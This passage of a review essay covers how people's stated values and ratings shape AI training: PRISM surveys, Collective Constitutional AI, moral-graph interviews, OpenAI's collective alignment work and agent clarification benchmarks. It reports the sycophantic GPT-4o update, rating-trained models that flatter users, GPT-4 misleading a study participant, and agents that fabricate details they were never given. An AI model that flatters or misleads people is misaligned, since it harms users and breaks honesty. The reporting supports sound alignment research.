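Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted the free-text descriptions into about 50 values. Truthfulness was the only widely shared value, appearing in 49% of answers. The next most common, a friendly, helpful or caring manner, appeared in 23%.

The 49% looks low beside an average of almost 90 on the factuality slider, but Schuman and Presser's experiments showed the same kind of gap between answers people chose from a list and answers they volunteered. The descriptions averaged only 40 words, and some people may have left out accuracy because they took it for granted.

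Most people who asked for truthfulness just used words such as "factual" or "accurate". Those who explained what they meant often differed. Some wanted reliable sources, preferably ones that experts agree on. Others wanted the AI to present every side and let them decide, and a few wanted facts they thought political correctness hid. An AI that reports the expert consensus on a disputed question would please people who trust experts but look biased to people who distrust them.

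Participants' other wishes conflicted. About 15% of participants mentioned whether an AI should seem human; 57% of them wanted it to and 33% didn't. Another 11% mentioned guardrails, the limits on what an AI will say; 65% of them were in favour and 23% against. People also attached conditions, such as "unless explicitly requested by the user", which a choice between two responses can't record. The survey question encouraged such conditions by mentioning that an AI might behave differently in professional work and in storytelling.

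Two people independently coded a sample of the answers and agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.49 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Small differences between categories are therefore unreliable, but truthfulness led by enough that it probably did rank first.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also checked 50 of the conversations for errors. Of the 12 responses they found with factual claims, nine contained at least one mistake. In two cases, the participant had picked the response with the most mistakes. Two cases are too few to show how common this is, but they show how people who want accuracy could end up rewarding inaccurate responses.

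### The same attribute measured in three ways

In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) tested whether people who say an attribute matters to them also reward it more. They used 29,347 first responses rated by 1,396 PRISM participants. They compared only responses that answered the same message from the same participant, so neither the topic nor a habit of scoring generously could explain the results.

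The researchers measured 12 features of each response's text. They used seven as proxies for the attributes on the survey sliders. For example, the count of numbers and capitalised words per 100 words was the proxy for being factual and informative, and a varied vocabulary was the proxy for creativity. The survey had not asked about the other five, which included length, lists and refusals.

Length had the strongest link with ratings. With the other features held equal, a response one standard deviation longer than the alternatives scored 5.6 points higher out of 100. Relevance to the message added 3.7 points, and lists and headings added 1.9, while refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" lowered scores by 2.1. The median response was only 57 words long, so people seem to have preferred about 80 words to 40. The result may not hold for answers several pages long.

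Participants who prioritised an attribute gave almost no extra weight to the text feature used as a proxy for it. This could mean that people don't know what they want, or that the features were poor proxies, as most of them were. The count of numbers and capitalised words was almost unrelated to how factual people thought a response was, whereas longer responses did seem more factual.

So the researchers tried two other measures, both based on what people perceived. The table shows how well each of the three measures matched people's stated priorities. A match of 1 would mean that a person who prioritised an attribute one standard deviation more than another person raised their rating by 1 point more for each standard deviation by which a response improved on that attribute.

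| Measure of the attribute | How it works for "factual and informative" | Average match |
|---|---|---|
| One text feature | Counts figures and capitalised words | 0.00 |
| Mix of all 12 text features | Weights each feature by how well it predicts which responses seem factual | 0.33 |
| Other people's perceptions | Averages how factual other participants found the model that wrote the response | 0.85 |

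The match with other people's perceptions was largest for helpfulness (1.50) and good writing (1.43), and only 0.17 for reflecting the participant's values. This makes sense, because a stranger's opinion that a model shares their values is weak evidence about whether it shares anyone else's.

The match reflects more than a general liking for good models. The average match was 0.93 when this measure was tested alone, but it fell to −0.06 when Chen and colleagues paired each priority with perceptions of the wrong attribute. However, models that seemed strong on one attribute usually seemed strong on the others, and after the researchers removed this shared impression of quality, the match was 0.29. Averaging many people's opinions also gives a steadier measure than one feature of one short text, which may explain part of the advantage.

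### Asking for shorter answers

Participants also commented on each conversation in their own words. The researchers wrote rules to find requests about length in these comments. The rules detected at least one request for shorter answers from 7% of participants and at least one for longer answers from 24%.

People who had asked for shorter answers in their other conversations did give length less weight in their ratings, and those who had asked for longer ones gave it more. By this estimate, someone who asked for brevity every time would value length 6.2 points less than someone who never mentioned it, roughly cancelling the usual reward of 5.6 points. But few people were that consistent, and an increase of one standard deviation in requests for brevity lowered the weight by only 0.8 points, so someone who occasionally asked for brevity probably still rewarded longer answers.

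The link was weaker but still present when the researchers used only requests from earlier conversations. People's relative priorities on the survey sliders added no detectable information about how much weight they gave to length. The size of the effect is uncertain because the rules for detecting requests missed about four in five of those that a human coder recognised.

The calendar assistant would therefore learn more by asking whether its user wants a two-line answer or a full comparison of the job offers than by asking how much they value clarity.

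### Predicting the next rating

What people say they value can match their ratings on average and still be little use for predicting one person's next rating. Chen and colleagues tested this by starting with a pooled model, which treated everyone alike and used each response's text, its position on the screen and which AI model wrote it. The pooled model picked the higher-rated response in 65.8% of pairs. They then added different kinds of information about the person.

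| Change to the pooled model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add stated priorities, matched to text features | −0.23 |
| Add stated priorities, matched to others' perceptions | +0.02 |
| Add demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 |
| Add the person's comments on other conversations | +0.13 |
| Add the person's past liking for particular models | +0.13 |
| Use a more flexible pooled model, with no personal information | +1.11 |

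A gain of 0.13 points is about one more correct prediction in every 770 pairs. The better pooled model gained one in every 90.

The analysis found stable differences between people, especially in how much they rewarded length, but a typical participant had only six conversations, which is too few to measure one person's tastes. When the researchers estimated each person's tastes separately from two halves of their conversations, the two estimates had an average correlation of only 0.02. In simulations with so little data, real differences of the estimated size also produced correlations below 0.05.

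*LiteraryTaste* (Chung, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025) asked 60 readers about their habits, favourite genres and the qualities they look for in a text, then showed each of them 100 pairs of short literary excerpts and asked which excerpt in each pair they preferred. A model trained on 90 of a reader's choices predicted the other 10 with 75.8% accuracy. A language model given only the reader's survey answers and demographics was 61% accurate, compared with 50% for guessing.

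The gap is probably smaller than it looks. The researchers trained their best model for ten rounds and kept the round that did best on the test choices, which inflates its score. A simpler method without this advantage reached about 62% from the same choices, hardly better than the survey answers.

Chung and colleagues suggest that their survey may have missed the tastes that mattered, that 60 readers may be too few to learn from, or that what people say about their reading may contradict what they choose. The first explanation seems likely, because knowing that someone likes crime novels does little to predict which of two 150-word passages they will prefer if neither is about crime.

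### The same people two years later

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) followed up with 530 of the PRISM participants in September 2025. They saw what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, and 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Given the chance to edit their answer, 47% did, though the edits were small on average. Agreeing with an old answer is easier than writing a new one, so the 92% doesn't measure test-retest agreement. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of these participants who used AI every day rose from 5% to 32%.

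The participants then talked to four versions of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, without knowing which was which. When they picked the best of four answers to their opening message, their choices split as follows.

| Version | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings, with an adjustment for each person | 31.8% |
| Trained on everyone's 2023 ratings | 28.5% |
| Original model | 22.0% |
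| Given a written description of the person | 17.7% |

As in Chen and colleagues' analysis, most of the gain came from pooled data. After full conversations, people rated the pooled version 4.3 points higher than the original, and personal adjustment added another 1.5.

The version with a written description did worst, but this is weak evidence against using people's words. Its answers were the shortest, and its disadvantage in people's choices and rankings largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for length. For about half of the participants, the description contained only demographic facts. Kirk and colleagues also expect this approach to work better with stronger models.

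People were not very consistent even within a single session. They rated and ranked the same four conversations, and the two measures agreed on the favourite 69% of the time. Their behaviour in the conversations, such as which model they wrote to first, matched their stated favourite only 30% to 39% of the time, compared with 25% for random picks. Kirk and colleagues also had GPT-4o play each participant, using the participant's demographics and what they had written about themselves and AI. When it read the participant's real conversations, it picked the same favourite as the participant 40% of the time.

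Participants found methods that rely on their stated wishes or ratings more acceptable (an average of 74 out of 100) than methods that infer preferences from sources such as chat history or demographics (53).

### Why statements and ratings differ

Poor self-knowledge may partly explain the mismatch, since people often misjudge what influenced them. It can't be the whole explanation, because a better measure of the attributes improved the match and requests about length tracked ratings. People may still not know what makes an answer seem factual to them. Someone who wants facts can find longer answers more factual and so reward length without meaning to.

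The reasons people gave in PRISM fit this account. These reasons closely followed people's impressions of the response they had chosen but were almost unrelated to its measured features. However, participants reported their impressions and reasons at the same point after the conversation, so some of the agreement may come from a wish to sound consistent.

People can also know what they want but struggle to describe it, and Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap between their participants' choices and written instructions to that difficulty. Requests about length worked fairly well, perhaps because "Shorter, please" is easy to write.

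Mismatched measures are the best-supported explanation, because the researchers found no match with people's priorities when they used text features and some match when they used perceptions instead. The evidence isn't conclusive, since the perceptions described models rather than single responses. That alone made them steadier, which could account for some of the improvement. Chen and colleagues propose an experiment that would vary quality and length separately and ask people about both before they rate anything.

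What people reward also depends on context. Length earned 1.7 more points in conversations about controversial topics, where refusals also lost fewer points. For most features, the weight people gave varied at least as much between one person's conversations as between people, so a single slider can't capture it. A user who tells the assistant to be concise may want one line about a meeting but two pages about a job abroad.

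### The flattering update to GPT-4o

Ratings can also reward behaviour that people might not endorse on reflection. In the 2025 study, both versions trained on ratings were more sycophantic than the others, flattering and agreeing with people too readily, and more inclined to act like a friend. Participants rewarded both tendencies, even after the researchers accounted for length.

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated the model behind it, GPT-4o, and began withdrawing the update within days. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

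The update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so OpenAI had reason to think the signal would help. But users' feedback can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI's checks before releasing the GPT‑4o update mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the formal tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI went with the users' reactions and later called that the wrong decision. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

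This explanation is OpenAI's early assessment of its own mistake, and the update combined several changes, so nobody outside the company can say how much the thumbs data contributed. The PRISM follow-up makes the explanation more believable because it found the same tendency in a controlled experiment, though with a much smaller model.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably recorded accurately what people liked at the time. If the calendar assistant's user complains about their manager after a bad day and the assistant tells them to resign tomorrow, the user might well give that advice a thumbs-up. Their earlier request for honest advice would be a better guide to what they value. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over problems with a model's behaviour even when user tests look good, so its testers' judgment can overrule what users reward.

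## Two ways of turning many people's statements into a training target

Ratings can teach a system what people like without anyone writing down a rule, whereas constitutional training starts from a written list of principles, called the constitution. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model writes two responses to the same request. A model then picks the response that better fits a principle from the list, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". These picks replace human comparisons in training a reward model.

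*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) notes that the public can read and debate a list of principles far more easily than thousands of choices by anonymous raters. But someone has to write the list, and at first a small group at Anthropic did. Two research projects have since tried to build a training target from what ordinary people say they value, one by having them vote on rules and the other by interviewing them.

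### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation in San Francisco, asked 1,002 American adults in 2023 to help choose rules for a chatbot. The sample matched the population on age, gender, income and region, but it included only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family. Pilots without that filter had attracted too much spam.

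Participants used a version of Polis, a website where people vote on one another's statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and after 30 votes they could add a statement of their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements. Participants cast 38,252 votes.

| Stage | What remained | Who decided |
|---|---|---|
| Submission | 1,127 statements | Participants |
| Moderation | 275 statements | Researchers |
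| Consensus threshold | Statements containing 95 distinct ideas | Participants' votes, with a cut-off set by researchers |
| Merging and rewording | 75 principles | Researchers |

The researchers removed three quarters of the statements during moderation. They cut duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and anything irrelevant or too garbled to follow, but preferred to repair statements when they could. For example, they changed "Never sexually harass" to "The AI should never sexually harass users." They removed "The AI should report illegal activity" because a written principle can't give a chatbot the means to report anything. Removing duplicates also discarded the number of people who had independently suggested the same idea, which open questions are good at showing.

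The researchers then scored each remaining statement by how widely people agreed with it. Polis had sorted the participants into two groups with similar voting patterns, one nearly twice the size of the other. The score multiplies the two groups' levels of support:

group-aware consensus = share of group A that agrees × share of group B that agrees

If 86% of each group agrees with a statement, it scores 0.74. If everyone in the larger group agrees and only 60% of the smaller one does, overall support is still about 86%, but the score is 0.60. The second statement would have missed the 0.723 cut-off.

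The researchers chose that cut-off to match the number of ideas in Anthropic's own constitution. They counted 95 distinct ideas there and took the public's highest-scoring statements until they had 95 ideas too. They wanted to compare the two lists, and thought that training was more likely to work on a list of similar length. The median statement scored 0.70, so more than half of the statements fell below the cut-off.

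Some of the excluded statements, such as "AI should have emotion" and "AI should not give advice", had little support overall. Others divided the groups, including one that put the common good above individual rights and one that put individual liberty above collective welfare. The researchers had written both of these as starting examples. Leaving them out avoids imposing one side's view, but users will still ask questions that depend on the issue, and the model will have to answer them.

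*Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes the process as a kind of majority rule. The consensus score was meant to prevent this, and it does protect a minority large enough to form one of the two groups. But it does not protect people with unusual views who otherwise vote like the rest of their group.

### What merging and rewording changed

Three researchers separately merged statements that seemed to make the same point, then settled their differences by discussion. They reduced ten statements about objectivity to four. They also combined "The AI should not have the ambition to rule or lead humans" with two other statements into a rule against controlling, ruling or leading humans, or trying to. The final principle is to choose the response "least likely to control, rule, or lead humans", which no longer mentions the ambition that worried one participant.

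Most of this is easy to follow because Huang and colleagues published a table of the merged statements, but one row seems to contain a copying error. It lists two statements about asking users for clarification under the principle about accepting all kinds of people, so the table doesn't show what participants wrote for that principle.

The researchers then turned each statement into an instruction for comparing two responses. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful", which keeps most of the original meaning. The conversion changes absolute rules more. "The AI should never provide misinformation" seems to have become "Choose the response that is least intended to provide misinformation." The judge must then pick a response even if both contain false claims, and a false claim made in good faith arguably satisfies the principle.

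The researchers also gave all 75 principles equal weight, regardless of support, although they acknowledge that some probably matter more to people than others. If enough participants had agreed that an AI should help people spend more time with their families, the resulting principle would have had the same weight as "Choose the response that is more convenient", and the model would have had no guidance on which to follow when the convenient answer was to accept an evening meeting.

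Some of the principles conflict. One favours responses that go along with the conversation "without filter", while another favours those that least promote hate speech. Huang and colleagues left such trade-offs to the model, and say that choosing between conflicting principles will need much more human input.

### How the public's model differed

The researchers trained one model on the public constitution and another on Anthropic's standard one, keeping everything else the same, including the human feedback used to train for helpfulness. About half of the ideas in the two constitutions overlapped. The public constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour. It had no close match for the standard principles about not seeming to be a medical authority or about being suitable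 for children.

The two models did about equally well on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, and raters found them about equally helpful. On a test of social stereotypes, the public's model showed less bias in all nine categories. On harm, the models' ratings differed by 22 Elo points, which means one would win about 53% of comparisons. The difference was barely statistically significant. The paper labels the measure "harmfulness" in one place and "harmlessness" in another, so it isn't entirely clear which model did better.

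The model trained on the public's principles gave answers to opinion-poll questions that were 2 to 3 percentage points less representative of every American political group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it more often declined to give an opinion. Participants may have wanted this, since they had asked for an impartial AI.

The researchers also wrote prompts to bring out differences between the models. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why it wasn't, while the standard model declined to take a view. Two other answers show how a principle can have unintended effects. One public principle favours the response that is "least scary", and the public's model refused when a user asked for a very scary story. The person behind that principle may well have meant that an AI shouldn't frighten people who don't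 want to be frightened. Another principle favours signs of "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the public's model answered that it was learning continuously and became smarter with more data. The standard model correctly answered that it didn't learn from new experiences. The public had repeatedly asked for truthfulness, but a different principle apparently led its model to give a false answer.

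These are single answers to hand-picked prompts, so they can't show how often this happens. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a model followed its constitution, and *C3AI* (2025) noted that nobody had yet investigated this for individual principles. *SpecEval* (2025) later tested how well models followed their own companies' documents, using a model from the same company as the judge. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84% adherence to Anthropic's constitution, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79% on OpenAI's equivalent. If those figures are a guide, even a principle that survives every stage of the process won't always affect what the model does.

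### Interviews instead of votes

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, argue that the problem starts with collecting comments. Two people can vote for the same sentence and mean different things by it, and looking for broad agreement can favour vague sentences. Their example is "Choose the response that has the most good qualities", a platitude that made it into the public constitution. Their criticism isn't always fair, since their list of supposedly shared values also includes "The AI should not give advice", which participants had rejected.

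Their alternative, moral graph elicitation, uses GPT-4 to interview people. They recruited 500 Americans, representative by age, sex and political affiliation, and let each choose one of three questions that a user might ask ChatGPT. In one, a Christian girl considering an abortion asks what she should do. In another, a parent asks how to make a 10-year-old do his homework. The third is about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. GPT-4 asked each participant what ChatGPT should consider in its answer. The median participant finished the process in 15 minutes.

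GPT-4 was instructed to get past slogans and rules to a value in the "thick" sense, meaning something a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. If a participant offered a rule, GPT-4 could ask what good thing the rule protected. It could also ask for a story from the participant's own life or about someone they admired. It then wrote a "values card" with a title, a one-line summary and a short list of things to pay attention to, which the participant could ask it to change. Ninety-seven percent of participants ended up with a card.

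One published interview shows how much can change along the way. The participant began by saying that the girl should do what Jesus would want and that an abortion would be murder. Asked for a personal story, they described once thinking they were pregnant at college, when they would have had an abortion. They remembered being scared and worried, and said they now tried to think of how others would feel. They also said they looked to the Bible for guidance. GPT-4 produced this card:

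| Religious Adherence | ChatGPT should help the user adhere to their religious beliefs |
|---|---|
| Situations | in which the user's religious beliefs guide their decisions |
| Feelings | of loyalty and blessing when following religious principles |
| Actions | that fit the user's religious beliefs |
| Consequences | of not following those beliefs |

The card keeps the part about faith but leaves out the fear, the concern for other people's feelings and the objection to abortion. It also adds "loyalty and blessing", which the participant hadn't mentioned. The participant accepted the card only if it applied just to Christians, because encouraging a Muslim or a Buddhist in their faith would violate the participant's own. GPT-4 replied that the card wouldn't guide conversations with all users, which was misleading because the study aimed to build a shared guide for the model. The participant's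 last reply about this was "Yes but only with fellow Christians", and the interview ended with the card unchanged.

### Which value is wiser

To combine the cards, Klingefjord and colleagues asked people to compare them. GPT-4 first checked whether a new card meant the same as an existing one, and if so showed the participant the existing card instead. It then looked for pairs in which the second value might be a wiser version of the first, and for each pair wrote a short story about someone who moved from the first to the second. Each participant read three stories and said whether the person had become wiser. If a majority thought so, the researchers drew an arrow from the first card to the second and labelled it with the context, such as advising someone in distress.

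On the parenting question, for instance, participants agreed that moving from "Inspiring Discipline" to "Igniting Curiosity" was a gain in wisdom when the issue was motivation. Both aim to give a child a sense of achievement, and according to the story, curiosity does so more effectively. Participants did not agree on whether curiosity or a healthy family environment was wiser, so the graph has no arrow between them.

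The finished graph had 85 cards and 100 arrows. The researchers used PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, to find the leading card for each context. A card ranks highly if arrows lead to it from other cards that rank highly, so a vote for one value also helps any value judged wiser than it. The researchers hoped this would bring out experience that a simple vote would miss. In 60 interviews, participants mentioned that they had had or considered an abortion, and the most common card among them was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this card rose in the PageRank order but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes. This result is encouraging, though it concerns only one card on one topic.

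About 4% of the time, people disagreed and no balancing value could be found, so the researchers left the conflict out of the graph. The public constitution similarly leaves out the questions that divided people most. The religious participant's card ended up in a branch won by "Faith-anchored personal growth", under which ChatGPT should consider the user's own relationship with their faith and their personal conscience, which is quite different from "Don't do it."

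### What the 89% figures show

Afterwards, 89.1% of participants agreed that the values they had submitted and voted for expressed what they cared about. Participants also saw their card beside two neighbours in the graph, one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their card's position was fair. People whose first answers were strongly ideological felt as well represented as everyone else.

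These are self-reports from people who had just spent 15 minutes with an attentive interviewer. Barari and colleagues found that people accept a chatbot's summary of their answer far more often than human coders do, so some of the 89% is probably politeness or a general tendency to agree. Klingefjord and colleagues partly guarded against this by asking similar questions of two groups of 300 people who had used Polis. The interview process scored higher on every relevant question, which suggests that people preferred it to voting on statements but doesn't show that the cards were accurate.

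A better test would be to show some participants a stranger's card on the same topic and see how many accept it as their own. The study hints at what might happen, because when GPT-4 replaced someone's card with an existing one it judged equivalent, 95% of people felt the replacement represented them well. Either GPT-4 was very good at recognising shared values or people readily accept a sympathetic description, and the figure doesn't show which.

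The fairness result is also narrower than it sounds. An appendix to the paper presents the same 89% as the share of people who endorsed the winning value over their own. But agreeing that a card is in a fair place, after seeing its two neighbours, is a weaker statement than preferring someone else's value. GPT-4 also wrote the stories that people judged, and Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants. Showing half of the participants the same move in reverse, from curiosity to discipline, would reveal how much of the graph depends on the stories.

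Klingefjord and colleagues had not trained a model on the graph, so nobody could judge how one behaved. They demonstrated the graph with GPT-4, which they instructed to look up suitable cards during a conversation with one of the researchers. In 2024 they were fine-tuning a model on a new, larger graph and expected to learn soon whether users preferred it. There appears to be no published evaluation of a model trained on a graph built from people's answers.

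### OpenAI starts from examples

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an exercise that asked people to judge responses instead of writing rules or discussing their values. OpenAI wanted to compare the public's views with its Model Spec, the published description of how its models should behave. It recruited about 1,000 people who could read English, living in 19 countries, with a third in the United States. Each person ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably disagree, and explained their choices.

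A reasoning model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec. Its rankings agreed with people's about 80% of the time. Agreement was highest on honesty, fairness and objectivity, and the largest gaps were on political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. If the 80% counts pairs of responses, a random ranking would agree half the time. OpenAI also warns that the ranking model was trained on human preference data, so some of the agreement may come from that training and not from the Model Spec.

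OpenAI tried two ways of turning the gaps into new wording. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed changes, and kept those that brought the ranking model closer to the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether people's written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed preferences the automated method missed, such as wanting a model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, but a researcher couldn't read responses from a million people.

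The company then reviewed the proposals internally against its safety policy, its product plans and risks that participants hadn't considered. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), one adopted change was to the rule on political persuasion. The old text allowed "general persuasive political content" as long as it didn't exploit the characteristics of particular people or groups to manipulate them. The new text allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience" on the same condition, regardless of the politician, party or topic. The change mostly clarifies the existing rule.

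OpenAI did not adopt two other popular requests. Many participants wanted political content tailored to particular audiences, and a large share wanted the model to write erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI rejected the first because of the risk of large-scale political targeting and postponed the second until it had done more research on safeguards, an outcome LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) also reports. Both concerns have merit. Someone ranking four answers to a single prompt, for example, has no reason to consider the effects of a campaign sending a different message to each of a million voters.

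OpenAI announced the changes before it had made them, so the announcement is not evidence that its models behaved any differently. The company has kept revising the document since. The August 2026 revision, summarised in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), covered other topics, such as how models should relate to teenagers.

### Who decides, and what is left of the answers

| | Public constitution | Moral graph | OpenAI's exercise |
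|---|---|---|---|
| What people provided | Short rules and votes | Interviews and judgments of wisdom | Rankings of responses, with reasons |
| Who wrote the final wording | Researchers, staying close to the statements | GPT-4, with edits by each participant | OpenAI |
| Who could reject a popular idea | Researchers, during moderation | Researchers, through their definition of a value | OpenAI's internal reviewers |
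| What people's answers became | 75 principles | 85 cards and 100 comparisons | Edits to an existing document |
| Training | A research model | No published result | Possible later effects on OpenAI's models |

Participants had the most influence over the wording of the public constitution. Many of its principles are close to what somebody typed, including odd ones such as favouring responses with the least jealousy towards humans. But the process kept none of the reasons behind the statements, and a rule such as "least scary" is hard to apply sensibly without knowing the reason for it.

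The moral graph keeps reasons and contexts, and a reader can trace a winning card back to the people who submitted it. However, it keeps fewer of people's own words and by design excludes much of what they say first, because an instruction such as "Don't do it" doesn't count as a value until GPT-4 has identified a value behind it. Supporters would say that the interview gets closer to what people care about, but the religious participant might object that it removed what they had come to say.

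OpenAI's exercise keeps the least of the participants' original answers in the final text, and the company makes the final decisions. But all its participants judged concrete behaviour, which makes it easier to see what they were approving. Huang and colleagues regret not having shown their own participants such examples, since people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. OpenAI also published its participants' answers, so outsiders can check which requests it declined.

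None of the three projects went back to its participants with the finished result and asked whether a model that followed it behaved as they had intended. OpenAI lists this among its project's limitations. Checking needn't take long, at least for a sample of principles. For example, the participant who asked for an AI that wasn't scary could have said in under a minute whether that ruled out ghost stories.

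## From a stated wish to a plan an AI can carry out

An assistant can't act on "I want a calmer life and more time with my family" until it has turned the wish into a plan. For example, it could help the user work a shorter week for less pay, turn down a promotion, or move nearer to relatives. Each plan would satisfy the wish but relies on assumptions that the user hasn't confirmed.

| Plan | Money | Timing | Other people |
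|---|---|---|---|
| Shorter week for less pay | The household can pay the mortgage on about four fifths of the salary | The workload shrinks along with the hours | The employer agrees, and the family is free on the extra day |
| Refuse the promotion | The present salary will still be enough in five years | The present job is calm enough, and another offer will come if the user needs one | The manager won't hold the refusal against the user |
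| Move nearer to relatives | The household can afford the move and any income it loses | A few hectic months are a fair price for calmer years | The user's partner can find work there, and the relatives plan to stay |

The plans also interpret "family" differently. A free Friday would mostly give the user time with a partner and children, while a move would bring them closer to parents or siblings. A fact the user didn't think to mention can rule a plan out. If they want to stay in the same city, moving would be a mistake however much they miss their parents.

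Two people with the same wish may need to make different choices about the same job. Suppose the promotion pays 25% more, and the company would let the user work four days a week for 80% of the new salary. Because 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, the user would earn what they earn now and have Fridays off. Someone who dreads the extra responsibility should refuse, but someone whose only problem is the hours should probably accept.

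### When another question is worth its cost

The assistant can decide whether to ask by comparing the cost of a question with the cost of a wrong guess. Suppose it gives the shorter week a 50% chance of being the plan its user would endorse, refusing the promotion 30%, and moving 20%. A wrong plan costs the user 10, in hours of trouble or any other unit, and a question costs 1. If the assistant acts now, its best guess is the shorter week:

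expected loss of acting now = (1 − 0.5) × 10 = 5

A question that reliably identified the right plan would reduce the total to 1, so the assistant should ask. With these numbers, it should act without asking only if it is more than 90% sure that one plan is right.

Most questions leave some uncertainty. Suppose the assistant asks whether the user would accept less pay, and only someone who wants the shorter week would say yes. There is a 50% chance that the user says yes, which settles the matter. If the user says no, the probability that they want to refuse the promotion rises to 60% and the probability that they want to move rises to 40%, which leaves an expected loss of 4. The average remaining loss is therefore 2, or 3 after adding 1 for asking the question. Asking first whether the user would move would bring the total to 4, so the question about pay is the better one to start with.

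Expected information gain might rank the questions differently, because it doesn't measure whether the uncertainty affects the plan. Asking whether the user would rather have Mondays or Fridays off might give a full bit of information, but the answer wouldn't help the assistant choose between the three plans.

Some mistakes also do more harm than others, so the safer first step can be towards a plan the assistant thinks is less likely to be what the person wants. Asking an employer about a four-day week is easy to take back, so a mistake there might have a loss of 3, while a mistaken move might have a loss of 40. If the assistant thought moving was 50% likely to be right and the shorter week only 20%, the expected loss would be 20 for moving (0.5 × 40) and 2.4 for asking about the shorter week (0.8 × 3).

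The calculation depends on accurate probabilities. An assistant that is 95% sure when it should be 50% sure calculates an expected loss of 0.5 and decides not to ask, although the actual expected loss is 5. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) contrasts methods that weigh whether a question is worth asking with a stricter standard, under which an agent must look or ask however unlikely a problem is. That standard would protect users from an overconfident assistant, but applying it to every meeting would mean constant interruptions. It makes more sense for steps that are hard to undo, such as sending a letter of resignation.

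### What agents do with vague instructions

AI agents often guess when they should ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes an earlier benchmark in which agents tended to make up missing details they needed to use a software tool. In another, ten language models consistently asked too few questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on.

When an agent guesses what a user wants, its failures can be hard to spot. *AmbiBench* (2026) tested agents that operate a phone. AutoGLM, which cannot ask questions, completed 65.2% of its tasks when the instructions were detailed and none when they were ambiguous. Some agents met many of the requirements by guessing them from general knowledge, so their work looked plausible even though they had failed the task. Fairy, which could ask questions but was worse at following detailed instructions, scored 26.2% when the instructions were incomplete.

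Even agents that can ask questions often don't. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tested agents that use a computer on behalf of different kinds of people. Users mostly left out requirements in tasks that involved finding information, yet only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question in more than 5% of these cases. In tasks that involved taking an action, agents asked in 78% of cases when the user wanted to review things first, mostly to confirm, and in 16% when the user told them to go ahead. A user who wants the assistant to check before it contacts an employer should therefore say so.

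The agents in *PersonaCUABench* also chose their questions badly. Of the 609 questions they asked, 24% were about a requirement the user had left out, 53% were about one the user had already stated, and 23% were unrelated to any requirement.

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, directly tested whether agents know which facts matter. They built 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers, and hid some facts that changed the best plan and others that sounded similar but did not. Agents uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, which is slightly better than asking at random. An assistant with the same weakness would ask about Mondays and Fridays almost as often as about the mortgage.

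Models make different mistakes when asking for clarification. In *LHAW* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks, GPT-5.2 asked for too much clarification in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, while the Gemini models were the most likely to ask for too little, at 31%. The most common fault overall was a badly built question, usually several questions packed into one. Across all models, judges flagged too little clarification in 26% of runs with questions, and in 48% of those that failed. Asking too little may have caused some of those failures, or harder tasks may have caused both the failures and the lack of clarification.

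Training seems to help agents recognize when to ask for clarification. An agent trained with *CLEAT* (2026) asked a question before answering 85.6% of vague instructions. When the test also included complete instructions, the agent judged correctly whether to ask 83.95% of the time. This test measured whether the agent noticed that something was missing, which is easier than judging whether the missing fact would change the plan.

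### How much the answers help

A question is useful only if the person can answer it and the agent uses the answer. *Asking What Matters* (2026), which is about software tasks, sets two separate requirements for a question. It should target information likely to make the task succeed, and typical users should know the answer. Someone who wants a calmer life can say whether they have a mortgage, but they may not know whether their manager would agree to a four-day week.

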